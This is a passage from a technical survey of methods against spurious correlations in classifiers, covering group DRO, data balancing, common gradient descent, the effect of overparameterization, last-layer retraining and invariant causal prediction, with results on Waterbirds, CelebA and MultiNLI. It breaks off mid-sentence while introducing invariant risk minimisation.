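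For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best achievable value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to training time.

### Three benchmarks and the first results

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that later work has used ever since.

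The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs along pixel-level outlines and pasted onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds are on land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which makes accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure.

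The CelebA hair-colour task has 162,770 training photographs in four groups. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 photographs. MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, has 206,175 training examples in six groups, one for each combination of three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. Its smallest group has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

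They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and a BERT model on the text. Each cell gives average test accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy, in percent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | – |
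| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO outperformed ERM only on Waterbirds. The networks fit almost every training example, even in the smallest group, so there is almost no training loss left for the constraint to reduce.

The methods in the other two rows keep the network from fitting every training example. The strong penalty grows with the squared size of the parameters, and is 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping ends training after one pass through the images or three passes through the text. Either change more than doubled group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but only early stopping helped on MultiNLI.

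ERM still had low worst-group accuracy under the same restrictions. It reached 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA with the strong penalty, and 6.7% and 25.0% with early stopping. A restricted network has to get some examples wrong, and minimising the average loss puts most of those errors in the smallest groups, where they raise the average least. The large gains in the table therefore come from combining group DRO with a restricted network, which lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

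### Adjusting for group size

A low training loss means less for a small group than for a large one. In the group DRO model with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, but for the largest group the gap was only 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the expected gap and minimise

max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g },

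where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the designer tunes.

In the bird example with C = 1, the allowance is 0.20 for a group of 25 photographs and 0.046 for a group of 475. A conflicting group of 25 with a training loss of 0.10 then counts as 0.30, while a group of 475 with a loss of 0.20 counts as about 0.25. The allowance does not depend on the model, so adding it to an average loss would not affect training, but here it can change which group has the maximum.

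The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were already more even, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. The best value of C for Waterbirds was 2. When C was 4, the smaller groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

### Equal weights are often enough

The bird example does not need changing weights. If each group has a fixed 25% of the weight, the background rule's error rate is 50% and the shape rule's is 10%, so minimising the average error already favours shape. Reweighting also changes the best rule that combines both cues. The background now matches the bird half the time, so its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.94 to ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, and the rule uses shape alone.

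Two simple methods give every group equal weight. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 100 of the 1,000 bird photographs. On the real benchmarks, subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared both with group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

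| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The three methods that use group labels differed by a statistically significant margin only on MultiNLI. Subsampling was about seven times as fast per pass through the data as group DRO, and it depended much less on restricting the network. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly restricted models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 10.3 points for group DRO.

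It is odd that discarding 95% of the data can help, since more data normally means lower error. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues partly explain this for linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the classes. Examples in the tails of the distribution are important in determining where these classifiers place the boundary, and a larger group usually contains more extreme examples.

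Sagawa and colleagues had measured worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA for ERM with standard settings. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 85.5% and 79.7% without any group labels in training, probably because they searched a wide range of settings and used a labelled validation set to find the model with the best worst-group accuracy. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead, the scores of all the methods dropped by 10 points or more. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Some of the improvement attributed to a robust objective may therefore come from the labels used to pick the final model.

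### What changing the weights still adds

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues had also found an advantage earlier, with group DRO reaching a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for their reweighted model.

Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so relying on them gains a model little accuracy on MultiNLI, but equal group weights give those pairs half of the total weight. A pair in the smallest group then counts 44 times as much as a pair with the same label and no negation word. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too strong a measure for such a mild spurious correlation, and that the harm from using so little of the data cancels the benefit. Group DRO raises a group's weight only while that group's loss is high relative to other groups' losses. The conjecture fits the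 results, but neither experiment rules out other differences between MultiNLI and the image datasets as the explanation.

Fixed weights can also select the wrong rule when groups differ in difficulty. Suppose one rule has an error rate of 2% in three groups and 30% in the fourth, and another has 10% in all four. Equal weights select the first rule because its average error is lower (9% against 10%), while group DRO selects the second because its worst-group error is lower (10% against 30%).

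A designer could try to find better fixed weights. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of weights always reproduces the group DRO solution, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their example with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

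Group DRO can help even when the groups are not exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four unrelated attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Lipstick is closely related to gender in celebrity photographs, so the result is little evidence that group DRO would help a designer who has no idea which feature is spurious.

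### When the worst group is noisy or tiny

Group DRO also puts too much weight on mislabelled examples when they are concentrated in one group. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) shows this with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, where 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups were flipped. That group's loss stayed above the others' throughout, so group DRO ended up training on it alone.

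Differences in group size can cause similar waste. In another of their tests, the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and each group's best boundary was rotated 30 degrees from the previous group's. The middle group's boundary suits all three best. Group DRO approached it by putting half of the weight on each of the two outer groups, so the 2 examples in the third group carried as much weight as the 499 in the first.

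Their alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), weights groups by how much training on each one helps the groups as a whole. If g_i is the gradient of group i's loss, a small step on group j lowers the loss of group i by roughly the step size times g_i · g_j. CGD gives more weight to group j when the sum of these products over all i is large. A group with random labels tends to have a small sum, because fitting noise doesn't help the other groups. If training on one group had no effect on the others, the weight update would be the same as in group DRO.

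CGD reduced the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25 in the noise test and from 0.77 to 0.59 in the rotation test. In another test, a spurious feature always matched the label in one group of 490, matched it 60% of the time in a second group of 490, and never matched it in a group of 20. Group DRO divided its training between the first and last of these groups, where the feature perfectly predicted the label but in opposite directions. CGD concentrated on the second group, where the feature was nearly useless, and reduced the worst test loss from 0.70 to 0.43.

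On the standard benchmarks, CGD raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.1% to 90.0% on CelebA, with no real difference on MultiNLI. Piratla and colleagues also ran five tests from WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Group DRO did worse than ERM on four of them, while CGD roughly matched ERM. Most of those differences are within a standard deviation, so any one of them is weak evidence. All four tests defined their groups without using the label. Mixtures of such groups need not break any particular correlation, just as mixtures of seasons did not for the birds. The fifth test, CivilComments, defined groups by both label and attribute, and there group DRO reached 70.0%, CGD 69.1% and ERM 56.0%.

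CGD gives up the worst-case objective in exchange. Piratla and colleagues prove that it reaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the plain average of the group losses. In the example above, this equal-weights objective favours the rule with a 30% error rate in one group. If a designer must guarantee a minimum standard for every group and the groups conflict, an algorithm that favours steps with wide benefits can leave one group below that standard. This objection is strongest where some groups have much worse labels than others, and there the better remedy may be to fix the labels.

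### When group membership is uncertain

Group DRO assigns each example to exactly one group. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, and Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, argue that forcing these images into one group discards information and can penalise the model disproportionately. For example, a landbird in front of a marsh labelled "water" joins the small group of landbirds on water, where each example has a large influence.

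They replace the label with probabilities. If a separate classifier puts the chance that the marsh counts as water at 60%, the bird counts as 0.6 of an example among landbirds on water and 0.4 among landbirds on land. Writing Q_g(x) for the probability that x belongs to group g, and ñ_g for the sum of these probabilities over the training set, the method minimises

max over g of { (1/ñ_g) Σ Q_g(xᵢ) ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + C/√ñ_g }.

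If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

Ghosal and Li separated the effect of soft membership from that of the classifier by training one group classifier on the labelled validation set and using its output both as hard labels and as probabilities. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA with hard labels, and 91.0% and 90.0% with probabilities. With only 5% of the validation labels, using probabilities instead of hard labels raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CelebA.

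The comparison shows that a designer who has to estimate group membership should keep the uncertainty of the estimates. It is weaker evidence against accurate hard labels. With the true labels for every training image, ordinary group DRO reached 90.7% on Waterbirds. Soft membership reached 91.0%, but the difference is within the variation between runs. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.7%, 1.3 points below soft membership, but its standard deviation was 1.5 points. The stronger case for soft membership is that it does about as well with far fewer labels. It reached 89.4% on CelebA with 988 labelled photographs.

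### Group DRO in the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still the standard baseline for methods that use group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for instance, has eight baselines, and group DRO is the only one that trains on full group labels.

Group DRO no longer has the best scores. In a table in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), it has a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting, which trains a network with ERM and then refits only its last layer on a small group-balanced set, has 92.9% and 88.3%. Luo, Zhao and Liu's own method uses no group labels and reaches 89.5% and 85.7%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) claims higher worst-group accuracy for its method than for competing methods on both datasets. It uses group labels to select the final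 model for every method.

Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret, though. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, Piratla and colleagues measured 85.0% for group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues 87.1%, and Sagawa and colleagues 91.4% at their best settings. That spread is wider than most of the improvements reported for newer methods. Some comparisons also don't rerun group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019.

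Recent criticism focuses more on what the method requires. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the source of group labels is often unclear, that a handful of examples cannot represent the variety within a group, and that groups become even smaller when there are several spurious features. Suppose the bird photographs also carried a watermark that matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the background. Only two or three of the 1,000 photographs would then have both a background and a watermark that didn't match the label, or about one for each type of bird.

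Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and four other methods under that kind of scarcity. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of the training images to break the correlation, was the most consistent. To keep the methods comparable, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the spurious feature. Designers usually apply it from the start, so the study may understate how well group DRO can work.

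They also found that having so few minority examples in the validation set made the choice of model and settings unreliable. Sagawa and colleagues had expected this problem and balanced the Waterbirds validation set partly to avoid it. A validation set of 200 photographs with the same mix as the bird example would have five in each conflicting group, so a single photograph would change that group's measured accuracy by 20 points.

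## When the model already fits all its training data

With standard settings, group DRO and ERM reached the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. Both networks had fitted nearly every training photograph, which researchers call interpolation. Loss cannot be negative, so a model with zero loss on every example minimizes both the average loss and the loss in every group. It is therefore optimal for ERM, group DRO and any other weighting of the examples.

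A large network can reach zero training loss with many solutions, which give different answers on new photographs. It could classify birds by shape and memorise the blurred ones, or classify them by background and memorise the ducks in meadows. Which solution it learns depends on the implicit bias of the training procedure, meaning the kind of solution the procedure tends to reach when several fit the data equally well.

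### Counting the photographs to memorise

The shape rule gets 100 of the 1,000 bird photographs wrong, and the background rule gets 50 wrong. If training tends towards solutions that memorise as little as possible, it will produce a network that follows the background. Giving the conflicting groups more weight does not change these counts, but discarding photographs until every group has 25 leaves 100 photographs, of which the background rule gets 50 wrong and the shape rule only 10.

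A small linear model shows the same thing exactly. Its inputs include the background, coded as +1 for water and −1 for land, and the apparent shape, coded as +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. It also has 1,000 other features, one for each training photograph, which equal 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. These stand in for the incidental details by which a large network can tell one image from another, and they are all 0 for a new photograph. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, converges to the solution that fits every label with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Its coefficients are 0.67 for the background and 0.32 for the shape, whatever weights the groups had in training. On new photographs, its predictions therefore match the background whenever the two cues disagree. When the model is trained on the balanced set of 100 photographs, the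 coefficients are 0 for the background and 0.79 for the shape.

### Larger models do worse on the smallest groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, proposed this memorisation account after varying model size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They gave every group equal total weight in the loss. For CelebA they trained a small network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, formed up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs and fitted a logistic regression to them.

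| | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all the data | 0% | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models made most of their test errors in the smallest groups, even though they had fitted every training example in those groups. Without the group weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The weights helped only in models too small to fit all the training data.

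Average test error fell as the models grew, so a designer who considered only average error would have chosen one of the largest. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ERM, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data like the training data.

To find out which properties of the data were responsible, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 points. Each point had 100 noisy measurements of the label, with a variance of 100, and 100 of a spurious attribute, with a variance of 1. The attribute matched the label for 90% of the points. Averaging the label measurements gives the right label about 84% of the time, while averaging the attribute measurements identifies the attribute almost without error. A rule based on the attribute therefore leaves about 300 points to memorise, compared with about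 480 for a rule based on the label measurements.

The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at around 55%. A large model had the lowest worst-group error when the experimenters replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, and also when they made the attribute match the label only half the time. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the conflicting groups were small enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature, as one would expect from the counts.

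They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Among all classifiers that fit the data with a fixed margin, training leads to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For a classifier that uses the spurious feature, this sum grows with the number of conflicting examples, because it has to memorise them, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all the examples. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, but without any, reweighted training can keep it below one quarter. The theorem requires that at most one example in 2,001 is conflicting and that there are at least 100 conflicting examples, which means more than 200,000 examples in total. For more ordinary proportions, the evidence is experimental.

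The number of memorised examples also cannot explain every failure. If every bird is sharp, the shape rule leaves nothing to memorise, and the small linear model above gives shape a coefficient of 0.995 and the background 0.005. Yet Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple cue that was right 95% of the time, even though more complex cues were always right. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a core feature may be accurate but too complex for the training procedure to favour, and that their simulations leave this case out.

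The account explains why discarding data and reweighting it affect large models so differently, even though both balance the groups. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted model, trained on all the photographs, had a worst-group error of 25.6%, with almost the same average error (11.3% against 11.1%). On the balanced data, making the network larger lowered both worst-group and average error.

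### Different weights, the same final model

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weights lose their effect as training goes on. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

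The final models also labeled individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises agreement. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the weights. Removing images from one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the classes to compensate did not undo it.

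The usual log loss explains much of this. Let m be an example's margin, meaning the model's score in favour of the correct label. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m). A weight of 256 turns this into

256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5)),

so the example counts as if its margin were 5.5 lower. That makes a large difference when margins are around 10. But once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its scores. The margins keep growing, and a fixed handicap of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect. For linear classifiers, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same boundary, the one that leaves the widest margin.

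Those results concern fixed weights, while group DRO changes its weights throughout training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends them to any weights that settle at positive values. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each input xᵢ to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. The parameters therefore always differ from their starting point by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that reaches zero loss from the same starting point ends at the same parameters, though the path and speed may differ.

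For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks as their width goes to infinity. They also show that a weak penalty on parameter size does not help. If the penalised model can still reach a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. This fits the earlier group DRO results on CelebA, where only a penalty strong enough to stop the network fitting its training data made much difference.

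Networks in use depart from these assumptions in several ways:

- Designers usually stop long before the limit. Byrd and Lipton note that people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with extreme weights their BERT models took more than 100 passes to settle. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how weights can still affect generalisation when training lasts a finite number of steps.
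- Some common training techniques preserve part of the effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on squared parameters did so, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.
- Very wide networks of the kind in the theorems behave almost like linear models with fixed features, whereas ordinary networks change their features as they learn. For log loss, the wide-network result also requires a penalty, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

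The theory predicts the tie between group DRO and ERM on CelebA, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 16.9 points ahead, even though both networks had almost fitted the training data. The theorems describe what training converges to, and a network may still be some way from that when training stops. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but they point to comparisons on real applications where the robust methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

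They also describe a way to make weights matter permanently, by replacing the exponential tail of the log loss with a polynomial one. If the loss falls like 1/m², where m is the margin, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 16, however large the margin becomes. Linear classifiers trained this way have decision boundaries that depend on the weights.

### When fitting the data rules out invariance

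The reweighting theorems leave open whether some cleverer objective could fit all the training data and still ignore the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings none can. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y, which is +1 or −1, has the form

x = yμ_c + θyμ_s + noise,

where μ_c is the core direction and μ_s a spurious direction at right angles to it. The number θ, between −1 and 1, gives the strength and sign of the spurious link. It is 1 in the first environment and has some other value in the second. The goal is a linear classifier w with a low error rate for every possible θ. At a given θ the error rate is

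Q((w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖)),

where σ is the size of the noise and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w overlaps with μ_s at least as much as with μ_c, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time there.

The theorem applies to any pair of samples with more than 65 examples each, provided that θ in the second environment is not too negative. One can then choose the signal strengths, the noise and the number of dimensions so that three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%. First, a two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate stays below any chosen target for every θ. Second, it is possible to fit all the training data. Third, any learning rule that fits all the data with some minimum margin, however small, returns a classifier with an error rate of at least 50% for some θ.

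In this setting the ideal classifier, μ_c, fits all the training data, but so do many others, and with so many dimensions the data cannot identify the ideal one. Any part of w that is not a combination of training inputs is almost certainly close to perpendicular to both μ_c and μ_s, so it contributes almost nothing. The useful part is a weighted sum of training examples. To fit the examples from the first environment, the sum has to give them a certain amount of weight, which adds a μ_s component to w.

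The two-stage algorithm avoids this by splitting the data. It uses one half to fit a separate classifier for each environment. It uses the other half to look for the best combination of the two classifiers, while requiring that examples labeled +1 get the same average score in both environments. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The first classifier then contains about twice as much of μ_s as the second. Subtracting half of the first from the second cancels the spurious direction and leaves half of the core direction. The second stage has only two coefficients to set, too few to fit every example, so the requirement can affect the result.

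In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues tested group DRO and four methods that penalise differences between environments, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). All five improved on ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached ERM's, while the two-stage algorithm kept working.

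A test on Waterbirds gave a similar but weaker result. The experimenters added a penalty for unequal false negative rates on water and land backgrounds. In a single-stage model, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the model began to fit all its training data. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap between the two rates by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

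The theorem shows that bad settings exist, but not how common they are. It is strongest when one environment has far fewer examples than the other. If the two are balanced, it applies only when the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one and θ is near 0 in the second environment. It also covers only linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues believe that it extends further. Perhaps the largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes the core and spurious directions are random, so the learner has no prior information about either. Most image classifiers start from a network whose features are far from random, because it has already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

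### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) presented in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also has two stages. The designer first trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of numbers. The designer then trains a new last layer, a linear classifier, to predict the label from those numbers on a group-balanced set of photographs that the network has not seen. The network cannot have memorised these photographs, so the conflicting groups among them can still have a substantial loss for the new layer to reduce.

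The comparison by Luo and colleagues shows how much this can change. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.8 / 73.2 | 95.5 / 44.6 |
| Last layer refitted | 93.3 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 |

A linear layer can only combine the numbers it receives. If refitting the last layer doubles worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the frozen layers must already have encoded hair colour well enough to classify most blond men correctly. This suggests that the ERM network had already learned the core feature, but its original last layer gave that feature too little weight.

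A matched experiment in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same interpretation. Two ways of training the frozen layers produced worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 78.9% with their original classifiers. Refitting the classifiers on balanced data raised these to 90.6% and 90.3%, so the original ten-point difference had come from the classifiers. Both networks had been trained with an additional penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, so the result is not direct evidence about plain ERM.

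Refitting can raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out photographs are an imbalanced subset of the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found evidence that pointed to better group balance in the held-out set as the explanation. They had first suspected that held-out data helps by reducing neural collapse, in which a fully trained network's internal representations of each class bunch tightly together. They also found that two methods designed to work without a balanced set, CB-LLR and AFR, balance the groups implicitly. Holding data out may be useful, but it does not seem to be the main reason refitting works.

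It is less clear that the network learned the core feature from ordinary training on the benchmark. The image networks in these comparisons are typically pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many kinds of birds. Some of their ability to recognise a bird's shape probably comes from that pretraining, and a network trained from scratch on data with a strong spurious correlation might not have it.

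Retraining the last layer cannot recover a core feature that the frozen layers do not encode. The digit-and-vehicle networks of Shah and colleagues may have this problem, since their outputs hardly changed when the vehicles did. But the earlier layers may have encoded the vehicles without the last layer using them, which a test of outputs alone cannot rule out. Refitting the last layer on images in which the digits no longer predict the label would distinguish between these possibilities.

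Results on MetaShift, another image benchmark, give some evidence that features can limit worst-group accuracy. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary network gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. Luo and colleagues reached 79.1% by adding generated images of under-represented kinds to the training data before refitting the last layer. They also refitted on generated images, so the improvement may not come entirely from better features. On Waterbirds and CelebA, their method did slightly worse than refitting an ordinary network with real group labels, which suggests that the features there were already good enough.

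## Requiring the same relation in every environment

Group DRO and group balancing need a record of the spurious feature, such as the background of each bird photograph. Often nobody has recorded this feature, but the data include the country or hospital each example came from. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs from one country and 80% of those from another, while the shape identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time in both. The country labels are then enough to distinguish the two cues.

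Each country here is an environment. P_e is the distribution of data in environment e, and Φ(x) denotes the features that a model extracts from an input x. A predictor built on Φ is invariant if P_e(y | Φ(x)) is the same for every e. Some methods require only that the average label given the features is the same for every e. Neither condition limits the size of the error, so an invariant predictor can have a higher error than the background rule in every training environment.

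### Searching for causes

The idea comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, wanted to find out which of several measured variables cause a target variable Y. They relied on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something changes the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

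1. For every subset of the variables, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

The faster of the two tests fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

In one example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second.

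| Variables used | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 20 | error variance 30 | fails |
| X₁ | weight 1, error variance 10 | the same | passes |
| X₂ | weight 0.952 | weight 0.968 | fails, given enough data |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 0.09 and 0.91, error variance 0.91 | the same | passes |

The last subset passes because neither environment disturbs the link between Y and X₂. But X₂ is not in every subset that passes, so the method returns only X₁, the true cause.

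If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the method returns only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and if it passes, the variables common to all passing subsets must all belong to it.

The guarantee is one-sided, since the method may miss causes or return nothing. With a single environment it returns nothing, because the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, the method can identify every cause if there is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y. For some causal structures, one intervention on the right variable is enough.

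The split into environments also must not depend on Y or on anything Y affects. This rules out the groups that make group DRO effective on the bird photographs, because those groups are defined using the label. Hidden variables that influence both Y and its causes require a different, harder test. The search grows quickly with the number of variables, since 20 variables have more than a million subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider a causal graph over pixels an awkward assumption. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment on the method, points out that an analyst can seldom confirm a causal discovery with the data at hand.

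### What the invariant rule costs

The example above is a variant of one that Arjovsky and colleagues use to introduce their own method. In theirs, the noise in Y changes along with X₁:

- X₁ has variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1.

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

| | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
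|---|---|---|
| X₁, used alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂, used alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁, used with X₂ | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| X₂, used with X₁ | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. Invariant causal prediction rejects even this regression, because the regression's error variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

When both variables are available, regression relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y, because X₂ is a nearly exact copy of Y. A rule fitted at σ² = 10 has a mean squared error of (σ² + 100)/121 in an environment with a different σ², while the rule Y = X₁ has an error of σ².

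| Environment in use | Rule fitted at σ² = 10 | Invariant rule |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| σ² = 20 | 0.99 | 20 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

The invariant rule's error is eleven times the fitted rule's in the first training environment and twenty times in the second. The invariant rule does better only if σ² falls below 0.83, so a change in the noise alone is a weak reason to prefer it. A better reason is that the link between Y and X₂ might break. Suppose X₂ comes from a sensor that jams and always reads 100. At σ² = 10, the fitted rule's error rises to about 8,300, while the invariant rule's stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues want a rule that holds up under any change to X₁ or X₂, however large. Under such changes, any rule that gives X₂ weight has unlimited worst-case error, and predicting Y = X₁ is the only rule whose worst-case error is finite.

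### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with an optimisation problem that a neural network can take part in. The model has two parts, a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that works on the features. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

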